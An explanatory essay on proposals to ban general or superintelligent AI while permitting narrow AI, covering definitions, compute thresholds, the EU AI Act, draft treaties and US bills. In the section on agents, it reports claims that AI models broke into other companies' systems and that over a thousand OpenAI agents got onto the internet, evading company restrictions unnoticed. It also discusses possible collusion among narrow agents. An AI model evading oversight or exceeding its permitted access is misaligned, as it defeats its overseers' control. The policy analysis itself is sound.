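# Narrow AI and a Ban on General AI: Together, Instead, or Neither

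## The question and the background it needs

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is competent at one task or within one bounded domain, and of little use outside it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at nearly all such tasks. Since 2023, some researchers, campaigners and legislators have called for a halt to AGI, superintelligence, or the models that lead towards them. Many of these people want narrow AI to continue. Others would promote narrow AI without prohibiting anything. Critics doubt that a law could separate narrow AI from general AI.

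Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the usual example of narrow AI. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which helps biologists work out what the protein does and how a drug might bind to it. AlphaFold cannot draft a contract or repair a program. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a general-purpose model, meaning one that performs many tasks, whether or not it reaches human level across them. It writes code, does research and carries out long tasks alone. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), in tests before release the model helped engineers finish software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, and solved two open problems in black hole physics.

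A law that banned general AI but allowed narrow AI would permit AlphaFold. Depending on its wording, it could ban Claude Fable 5.2, ban only its successors, or affect neither for some time. Whether such a law would be wise depends partly on how much narrow systems can achieve on their own, and partly on whether work on them speeds up general AI or draws money and people away from it.

### Training, fine-tuning, FLOP and agents

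An ordinary program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. AlphaFold and Claude are neural networks, which consist mostly of numbers called weights. The largest models have billions or trillions of them. Developers train a network by running it on examples, scoring its output, and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the score, and they repeat this a huge number of times. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, uses the example of image recognition, where the network outputs a probability for each possible label and each adjustment raises the probability of the correct one.

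The score used in training largely determines what a network learns. A network scored only on chess learns chess. The basic training task of a language model is to predict text. Aguirre thinks doing this well takes many different abilities, because text records people doing a great many different things. He therefore finds it misleading to call language models narrow because of their training task, as some people have. OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, came out of training with capabilities that its makers had neither predicted nor intended.

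Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task or domain. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general-purpose language model on radiology reports, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. The product looks specialised, but it is still built on a general-purpose model.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. Aguirre put the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of early 2025 at roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, they would need around a billion years to do that many. People drafting rules like this measure because runs of this size need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors may be able to find. They can set a compute threshold, a number of training FLOP above which a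 rule forbids a run or requires monitoring. The measure's weakness is that it tracks the amount of computation used in training rather than what the model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year.

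An agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps of its own choosing. Developers usually make one by giving a general-purpose model tools, such as web search and the ability to run programs, and adding software that passes each result back to the model until the task is finished. Aguirre treats autonomy as a spectrum from passive tools that only supply information to agents that act independently. In his account, a system is AGI if it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence.

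By December 2026, general-purpose models working as agents do skilled technical work over long stretches. Besides the physics results, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and, in 30 hours, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The models also speed up the development of better models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Developers do not always control their agents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement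 Sen. Bernie Sanders issued to promote his bill, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems. It also says that more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages while getting round the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

### Four positions

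Aguirre would ban general AI and continue narrow AI. He directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He wants governments to "close the gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, chiefly by capping the computation that anyone may use to train or run a model. In their place he wants what he calls Tool AI, which people keep under control by limiting its autonomy, generality or capability. AlphaFold is an example, but Tool AI need not be narrow. He argues that tools can supply the medical and scientific gains that people hope for from AGI, whereas AGI would take power away from whoever built it.

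One can favour specialised work without asking for any prohibition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, urge the field to drop AGI as its single aim and pursue "multiple specific" scientific, engineering and societal goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes it harder to do good science, choose worthwhile goals and settle who gets to choose them, which is a case that does not depend on extinction risk. Research communities could make this change by themselves. It would not necessarily limit them to specialised AI, since a laboratory could pursue a very specific goal, such as a better battery, with a general-purpose model.

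Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban general AI and restrict most other AI work. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a cap on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. He would have states destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike if necessary. If he had a free hand, he might exempt systems trained only on problems in biology, without text from the internet, as long as training stopped before they started "talking or planning". He would drop the exemption if it complicated matters even slightly.

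MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* gives a reason to give up even that much. MIRI argues that a system that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually get smarter in general, because medical facts are "shadows cast by a larger world". The note sketches a way to delay this, in which a weak model strips research papers down to bare medical facts and developers then train a second model on those facts alone. MIRI does not call the scheme impossible, but it thinks almost nobody could run it with enough caution and would prefer not to try. Yet the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, explicitly exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The two documents are compatible if the danger lies in pushing a specialised system towards groundbreaking science, since a driving system stays well short of that.

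President Donald Trump wants to build general AI and rejects international control of it. At the United Nations in September 2026, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He describes AI development as a race in which the United States leads China. If winning depends on superintelligence, as he claims, narrow AI cannot make up for what a country loses by giving up general AI.

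Many people hold views between these positions. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors of a ban in Congress for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, asking for "a more measured approach".

### What a ban would forbid

People who say "ban" have different objects in mind, and the object decides how much besides narrow AI stays legal.

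Superintelligence is the most distant. The Future of Life Institute press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". On a literal reading, a ban on such AI would still allow a system that equalled a good professional at every kind of office work, along with everything weaker, so narrow AI would hardly need an exemption.

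What a ban on AGI would cover depends largely on how AGI is defined. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems that perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which he points out no single human can do. A ban using that definition would spare general-purpose models of ordinary human ability, which he is willing to build into controlled tools. But he also notes a weaker definition that already counts the advanced language models of 2024 as AGI of a sort. A law using that definition would cover products that companies had been selling for two years. He also mentions a leaked contract in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion, a definition that no regulator could apply to a model before its release.

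The strictest of the three bans would cover any general-purpose model stronger than today's. Scher and colleagues come close to this, proposing to prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research into better algorithms, while leaving existing models in use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much computation, and GPT-4 about twenty times, on the estimate that Aguirre uses. The limit is less severe than those ratios suggest, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. At a threefold reduction each year, they make up a factor of twenty in a little under three years, so by the end of 2025 a run just inside the limit could in principle have produced something like the GPT-4 of March 2023. Even so, narrow AI would be most of what developers could still improve under such a ban, which makes it pressing to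 know what narrow AI can deliver alone. If a ban covered only superintelligence, general-purpose models would remain available to do whatever specialised ones cannot.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar put forward in September 2026, covers more than its title suggests. Newspapers described it as covering AI that exceeds human cognition, but the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The word "match" extends the ban to AGI. The bill also forbids "precursor" traits, which are capabilities that could lead to superintelligence, including the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors themselves say today's models can automate such research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw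 systems already in use. Casar has insisted that it would not pause all AI, and he speaks warmly of medical breakthroughs.

### From the 2023 letter to the bills of 2026

The campaign for a halt began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It called on developers to spend the time on shared safety protocols and on making existing systems more accurate and trustworthy. A week later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it was not seeking a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. The proposal separated larger models from smaller ones and did not treat narrow models differently from general ones.

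More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised it, had not expected it to stop executives. Six months later, he told The Guardian (2023) that they had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

The institute's second appeal dropped the fixed term. On 22 October 2025, the institute published a statement demanding that nobody develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered it the same day. The early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who disagree on most other issues. Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher,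 described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. The statement has since gathered more than 134,000 signatures, according to the institute's website.

The statement aims at something further off than the letter does and would hold it back for longer. In Hardin's release, the institute also offered an explicit alternative, "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems" in health, energy and education, and several signatories made the same contrast in their own words. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The pollster's client was campaigning for that result.

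Congress took up the idea in 2026. A March draft bill, published by the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), quotes both the letter and the statement and proposes a moratorium on building new AI data centres. It would therefore restrict hardware rather than any kind of model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which followed in September, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the act as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" only against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought this bill might attract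 Republican votes. It would forbid an activity and could leave a very capable general-purpose model legal for every other use. When an interviewer asked Casar how it would work, he pointed back to the September act, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

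## What separates narrow from general AI

A law that bans general AI but allows narrow AI needs a way to tell them apart, and there are at least five possible tests. A regulator could look at the task developers built a system for, the range of tasks it can do, or the breadth of its training data. Aguirre would look for a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the European Union already has a legal definition of a general-purpose model. AlphaFold counts as narrow, or at least permissible, under all five tests, but coding models and several other systems that regulators would have to classify do not.

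### Task, data and range

The easiest test to state is the developer's purpose. Aguirre defines narrow AI as AI that developers deliberately train for one task or a small set of tasks and must retrain before it can do anything else. Chess programs and image recognisers qualify. This test would suit a regulator because developers know their purpose before they spend anything on a training run.

"Task" can mean either the score a developer uses in training or the use the developer has in mind. GPT-4 would count as narrow AI under the first meaning, because its training score rewarded little except guessing the next word. Any model would become narrow under the second meaning once a company advertised it for one purpose.

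Training models to predict the next word made them general-purpose because of what the text was about. The model reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 4.6 for a probability of 1%. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous amount of text.

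This formula has no term for arithmetic, but the text contains sums. A model can memorise a few of them, but it has to multiply to put a high probability on "408" after "17 × 24 =" if it has never seen that sum. Translating lowers its penalty on a French sentence printed beside the English original, and working out what a program does lowers its penalty on the program's printed output. Each skill improves the average only slightly, but with enough weights and text, the model acquires a great many of them.

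Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a language model learns to imitate almost every source of written text, so it can draw on broader knowledge than any single person has. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers to all sorts of requests, and Aguirre thinks it gains more generality from those people.

The same objective can produce a much narrower system when the training data is different. Developers can train a genome model to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence by nearly the same method, but the model will never hold a conversation. This is a reason to judge whether a system is narrow by its training data rather than its objective. Yudkowsky's possible exemption for systems trained only on biology, without text from the internet, uses training data in this way.

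A system trained on broad data can still be narrow. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the example of translation. A translation system benefits from knowledge of psychology, geophysics and chemistry, because people write about all of them, but its job is to turn one text into another. Drexler argued that training such a system for quality and efficiency would focus all its computation on translating. He wrote just before large language models took off. They now translate well as a by-product of general training, so developers have less reason to build the system he described. His logical point still holds for speech transcription, where a system processes speech on all kinds of subjects but only writes down what people said.

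"General" usually refers to the range of things a system can do. Aguirre connects this range with predictability. Nobody can foresee a top chess program's moves, but we know it will play chess. GPT-4's makers, by contrast, could not foresee what kinds of things their model would do.

The range of tasks a system can do is hard to measure. Driving could count as one task or as dozens, including reading signs, guessing what a cyclist will do and planning a route. Aguirre classes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, as general-purpose, and the voice assistants Siri and Alexa as narrow. A reader could reasonably classify them the other way around, and he says that his categories mark points on continuous spectra. A developer also can't measure a system's range until the system exists, which is too late if a ban is meant to stop it from being built.

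### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre avoids much of this difficulty because his prohibition does not depend on where narrow AI ends. It applies only to systems that have all three of his properties to a high degree. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, an online chapter of his essay, gives an example of a system with each property alone. An auction bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak, and does not act by itself. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is highly capable at one game and easy to control.

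He would also allow systems with two of the properties, although he expects them to carry more risk and to need "major efforts to manage". A self-driving car combines autonomy with skill, and an "oracle" that does nothing but answer difficult questions on any subject combines generality with intelligence. He compares such systems to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but remains a tool, rather than to a pet tiger.

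This makes it a test of danger more than of narrowness, and it would permit a good deal of general AI. The test is weakest on autonomy. Generality and intelligence mostly come from training, whereas autonomy depends heavily on the software around the model. Someone with a capable oracle can therefore turn it into an agent with all three properties without another large training run. Aguirre asks for "enormous care" with systems near the boundary, which is sensible but gives a regulator little guidance.

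### The European definition

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses a range test. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however the developer markets it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative criterion that developers can check for themselves, because the Commission decided that a precise list of tasks was not feasible. Under this criterion, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a written prompt.

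The threshold is low, at a tenth of the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. It corresponds roughly to a model with one billion weights trained on a large amount of data. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. According to the Commission, "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities".

The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy", so a model that meets its criterion may not count as general-purpose, and one that doesn't may still count. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on text from across the internet is probably general-purpose. A speech transcriber trained with the same amount of computation meets the criterion because it generates text, but it falls outside the definition if transcribing is all it does well. The same applies to a system that sings lyrics. Models for chess or weather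 do not meet the criterion, however much computation went into them. Disputed cases therefore depend on the range of tasks a model can do well.

*EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, still gives 10²³ FLOP as the threshold and reports that the Commission can fine developers from 2 August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

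A ban could not simply copy the AI Act's definition of general-purpose AI. Under the Act, models that meet the definition trigger duties such as keeping technical documentation, respecting copyright and publishing a summary of the training data, with further duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If a narrow model is wrongly classified as general, its developer has to do some paperwork under the Act but would have to end the project under a ban. The definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, which a ban on building general AI would need to cover.

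### Six hard cases

The theorem prover writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. The coding model writes and repairs software. The genome model has learned from the DNA of many species, and biologists use it to estimate the effects of mutations and propose new sequences. The medical chatbot is a general-purpose language model that its supplier has instructed to refuse every question outside medicine.

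| System | Task built for | Range of tasks | Training data | Aguirre's three properties | EU definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Allowed: capable only | Outside |
| Self-driving car | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow, unless it includes general text | Allowed with care: capable and autonomous | Outside |
| Theorem prover | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow if only formal proofs; broad if general text | Allowed: capable only | Probably outside |
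| Coding model | Narrow | Broad | Broad | Allowed as an assistant; a strong agent may be forbidden | Probably inside |
| Genome model | Narrow | Many tasks within one science | Narrow | Allowed: capable only | Outside |
| Medical chatbot | Narrow | Narrow as sold, broad underneath | Broad | Allowed while it only answers questions | Inside |

The European Commission's examples do not include these six, so the last column is based on its criterion and the closest examples it gives.

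All six are narrow by declared purpose, so an exemption based on purpose would cover them all. That includes the coding model, which is the most troubling of the six for supporters of a ban because programs can do an enormous variety of things and AI research consists largely of programming. Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants among his examples of Tool AI, on the understanding that a person decides what to do with the code. If the same model ran a research project by itself for a week, it would be at or near his forbidden combination. The coding model would probably also meet the EU's definition, because the Commission counts code as text and most coding models also read and write ordinary English.

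Whether the theorem prover counts as narrow depends on how its developers made it. If they trained it only on formal proofs, it resembles the chess program. If they fine-tuned a general-purpose language model on mathematics, it resembles the coding model and probably keeps many abilities unrelated to proofs. Both versions might be sold under the same name. A car maker faces the same choice between training a driving system on road data and building one from a model also trained on internet text.

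The genome model is hard to classify as narrow or general because it does many things, all of them with DNA. The Commission defines language as text or audio, so DNA presumably does not count, and even a very large genome model would fall outside the definition of general-purpose AI, for the same reason as a weather model. That would not make it safe, since the genomes of pathogens are also DNA or RNA sequences.

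Whether a medical chatbot counts as narrow AI depends on whether the regulator examines the product or the model inside it. The EU definition applies to the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the model inside a medical chatbot is still legally general-purpose. That seems right, because instructing a model to refuse a question leaves the ability to answer it in the weights. Removing that ability is a harder technical problem.

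Of the five tests, range comes closest to what a narrow exemption is supposed to protect. Data and computation are useful mainly because a regulator can check them earlier. A sensible exemption would probably use data and computation to screen systems and range to decide the doubtful cases, much as the Commission does.

### Narrow, tool, non-agentic and weak

Writers on AI often use "narrow", "tool", "non-agentic" and "weak" as if they were interchangeable. A narrow system handles a limited range of tasks, a tool is kept under human control, a non-agentic system does not pursue goals, and a weak system performs badly. AlphaGo is narrow but not weak, since it beats the best human players, and it is goal-directed because it plays to win. A small language model is weak but general, and a self-driving car is a narrow agent.

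The word "weak" is especially confusing because it has two nearly opposite uses. Aguirre's glossary gives "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI, and "weak" AGI as another name for general-purpose models that perform at an average human level. His Tool AI need not be narrow, so a law that permitted only narrow AI would forbid some of the tools he wants to build.

The distinction between narrow and non-agentic AI matters most for a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, an early signatory of the 2025 statement against superintelligence. He and his colleagues attribute dangerous agency to intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the ability to act on the world), and argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Developers can limit intelligence to one domain by training on a restricted dataset, or by training a small specialised system on the outputs of a general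 one. Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents of this kind, such as driving systems, might be safe enough to operate, but warn that several could collude. For the most important work, they recommend keeping the system's knowledge general and removing its goals.

The proposed system is called Scientist AI and has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data, and gives each a weight:

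P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

Here D is the data and T is a theory. P(D | T) measures how well the theory predicts the data. P(T) is the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data, and it falls exponentially with the length of the theory's description, so the shorter of two equally accurate theories gets more weight. A second part, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and averages over the theories:

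P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose two theories fit the results of a drug trial equally well and have equal weight. The drug has an 80% chance of damaging the liver under one theory and a 10% chance under the other. The inference machine should report 45%. An ordinary neural network might settle on one theory and give a wrong answer with high confidence.

Scientist AI would be general, since its theories could concern anything. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true, whereas a language model estimates what somebody would write. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would not be an agent, because each question has only one correct probability, so it could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. It would keep no goals from one question to the next, and its only action would be to return a number.

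According to the paper, people could turn Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident. Someone could keep asking it what an agent would do next to achieve a goal, and have another program carry out the answers. To prevent this, the paper proposes laws and treaties, along with a second copy of Scientist AI that blocks questions and answers with too high a risk of harm. In 2025 the design was also far from a working product. Researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short, specialised theories, which networks much smaller than the leading models could generate.

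If Scientist AI worked, a ban that exempted only narrow AI would forbid it, while Aguirre's rule would allow it as long as it stayed passive. People who fear AI mainly because it might act against them have reason to prefer Aguirre's rule, but those who expect someone to make the system autonomous, as happened with language models, have reason to prefer the stricter ban. Bengio and colleagues also hope to use Scientist AI to help build superintelligence more safely, which current public proposals to ban superintelligence would not allow.

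### Many narrow systems joined together

A laboratory could own a protein predictor, a translator, a theorem prover and a hundred other narrow systems. Whether together they amount to general AI depends on what connects them.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that general intelligence would arrive as a collection of this kind, which he called comprehensive AI services. He compared it to a large organisation. A chemical company, for example, needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. These fields overlap so little that different people can learn them in parallel, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. He expected AI to divide labour for the same reasons. As early evidence, he cited a translation network that had learned to send sentence fragments to different specialists among thousands of small sub-networks.

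Drexler pictured all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. Software can represent both requests and services as lists of numbers, and pass each request to the service whose numbers are closest. Some requests will land in a gap between the tiles, where a fixed set of tools fails. Drexler's collection includes services that develop new services, so it can fill the gap, though this takes more time and resources. He concluded that such a collection "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence", even though no single agent has all the abilities. In his 2019 slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that the "C" for "comprehensive" serves the same function as the "G" in AGI.

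On this account, the hundred tools in the laboratory remain narrow as long as people have to build the next one, and become general AI when the collection can extend itself. The Sanders and Casar bill treats that step, the automation of AI development, as a precursor to superintelligence. Drexler considered his arrangement safer than a single self-modifying agent, partly because developers can test stable components before using them. But he did not consider it entirely safe, because such services could help someone build a dangerous agent and the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in the whole collection needed more study.

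Six years later, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind considered the case in which nobody designs the collection. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, each well short of AGI. They give the example of a group of agents that produces a financial report, though no member can do financial analysis alone. One agent splits up the job, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then assembles the results.

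Tomašev and colleagues expect this on a large scale mostly for economic reasons. A leading model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents, and common communication standards let those agents find one another and exchange work. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents. It might develop gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced better software for distributing tasks. People might not notice it at first, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone, across many kinds of thinking. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the hypothesis and recommends monitoring that can detect AGI in a network as well as in one agent.

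A network of AI systems could fail a test of range even if every system in it passed, which would leave a serious gap in a ban that exempts narrow AI. The EU definition would also miss such a network because it applies to one model at a time.

The hypothesis supports the idea that narrow AI adds up to general AI less than it first appears to. The agents in the financial example search, read documents and write code. Developers now usually give these jobs to general-purpose language models with different tools, and Tomašev and colleagues note that the members of a group may be copies of one model. These agents fall short of AGI, but many of them are not narrow in the way that AlphaFold is. Part of the argument is also out of date. Tomašev and colleagues stress how uneven individual agents' abilities were, and say that most could not finish software tasks that take a person three hours. Single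 models have since completed far longer tasks, so the case for a patchwork now rests more on cost than on what one model cannot do.

Aguirre sees composite systems as an opportunity. In Keep The Future Human's chapter on Tool AI, he proposes combining AI components with ordinary software in ways that people can monitor and understand. Some components could be opaque, but none would be close to AGI. Only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable, and it would be "strictly controllable". By this he means that people must stay at the centre of the work and keep the important decisions, and that wherever the system acts alone, its designers must supply a guarantee that states the probability of failure and gives a reason to believe it. He hopes that mathematical proof can eventually provide such guarantees. At present it works for short programs and simple properties, and he calls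 the larger project very ambitious.

Aguirre and Tomašev's group at DeepMind disagree less than they seem to. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people who deliberately build a modular AGI could include safeguards, but they worry about one that assembles itself. Aguirre's composite, unlike an open market of agents, has a designer who can be held to a standard. His confidence is therefore reasonable for a hospital or laboratory that controls all the parts, provided that the guarantees materialise, but not for agents that strangers have connected over the internet. A regulator who accepted his composites would have to approve the connections as well as the components.

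Every composite also needs something to interpret a request, divide it up and judge the results. In the financial example, an agent does this. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork might form without a central coordinator, with agents buying skills from one another, but each agent would still have to identify the skills it lacked and recognise them in other agents. Aguirre considers today's general-purpose models reasonably capable of "running the show". If a ban left existing models in use, as Scher and colleagues propose, people could keep building composites around them. If it removed them, a person would usually have to do the coordinating, and the hundred narrow systems would be roughly as general as a set of laboratory instruments.

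## How proposed bans treat narrow AI

Most proposals to ban or pause general AI do not define narrow AI. They forbid large training runs or particular capabilities, and most narrow systems stay legal because they are small and lack those capabilities. The legal status of a few unusual narrow systems is unclear, and the proposals differ widely in how they treat them.

Two imaginary systems illustrate the differences. A car maker trains a driving system on road data alone, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It is narrow, but it took as much computation as a leading language model of early 2025. A small company builds a program that searches for faster ways to train neural networks and can do nothing else. The program is cheap to make, but a laboratory could use its discoveries to build better general models.

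### Limits on computation

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets anyone carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval from the coalition of states that administers the agreement, and the coalition monitors the runs. The agreement prohibits larger runs.

The draft lets people keep the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs around 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at its peak and perhaps half as many in a real training run. At the lower rate, 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP after about two weeks and 10²⁴ after about four years. A university group studying enzymes might never need to apply for permission, but a company that wanted to train a large genome model would have to work under inspection.

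Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they think setting the thresholds too high would be far worse than too low. States could change them during or after negotiations, and might have to as algorithms improved.

The ceiling limits the size of a training run, whatever its purpose. The driving system's run is 30 times over it, so the car maker would have to rely on the draft's exemption for narrow applications. Someone would then have to check that the system was as specialised as the company claimed.

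The search program is small enough to stay under the ceiling, but it would probably violate the draft's restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues include these restrictions because AI could keep improving through better algorithms even if training runs stopped growing. The coalition would forbid research that leads towards superintelligence, which clearly includes looking for faster training methods, and research that makes the agreement harder to verify. It would use interviews and whistleblowers to find violations.

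These restrictions, which Scher and colleagues describe as narrowly targeted, could still affect ordinary work on narrow AI. A cheaper way to train protein models may also be a cheaper way to train language models, so a group looking for one would want to know before starting whether the coalition counted its project as research on proteins or on training methods. For many specialised developers, these restrictions could matter more than the ceiling, which they would never reach.

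An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Scher and colleagues want few states to have a say in changing the rules, so that the rules can change quickly. The United States and China would presumably both have to consent to the most contentious exemptions.

Inspection should get lighter over time. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to tell whether someone was training a new model or only running an old one. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow more safe uses with fewer visits. Even so, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up beneficial AI capabilities, and they think it might have to last for decades.

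PauseAI (2024), a group that campaigns for a global pause, would allow more computation. It would forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² weights, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is expected by its developers to be more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI explicitly says that the rule does not target narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

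The exception depends on the word "general". Any decent chess program is better than GPT-4 at chess, and the imaginary driving system exceeds the limit on computation, but neither is general. PauseAI doesn't define the word. It would leave approvals to a new international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the new agency would have to decide whether coding models and other borderline systems are general.

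The agency would also have some power over plainly narrow systems. PauseAI wants to require the agency's approval for new training runs of any model above a certain size, general or not, and suggests a threshold of one billion weights. Taken literally, this rule would require the car maker to get a permit for its driving system, even though the ban would not cover it. PauseAI could limit the rule to general models, but developers could then avoid review by describing their models as narrow.

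PauseAI also expects that training a dangerous model might one day cost only a few thousand dollars. It suggests considering limits on publishing training algorithms and developing faster chips. As an example of an influential publication, it cites the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind almost all recent progress in AI. Such limits would also slow narrow AI, because specialised and general models use many of the same methods and chips. They are the only part of the proposal likely to affect the search program, because its makers might not be allowed to publish what it discovers.

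Any country could adopt PauseAI's rules alone, and the group particularly wants the United States to do so. But it does not expect countries to give up a competitive advantage for long unless others do the same, so it also asks for a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. If nobody learns to make the forbidden systems safe, the pause would become permanent.

### Caps, liability and lighter rules

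Aguirre proposes capping the computation used to train AI, which would limit how powerful it becomes, and the computation used to run it, which would limit how fast it operates. Governments would set the caps in law, and manufacturers would help enforce them by building security features into AI chips, much as they do with phones. These caps, too, would apply to large systems of any kind.

For systems below the caps, Aguirre relies heavily on liability. Someone harmed by another person usually has to prove carelessness to win compensation. Under strict liability, the person responsible for the harm must pay even if they were careful. Aguirre would apply this rule to developers of systems that have all three of his properties to a high degree. Developers of more limited systems would get "safe harbors" that legally protect them from strict liability.

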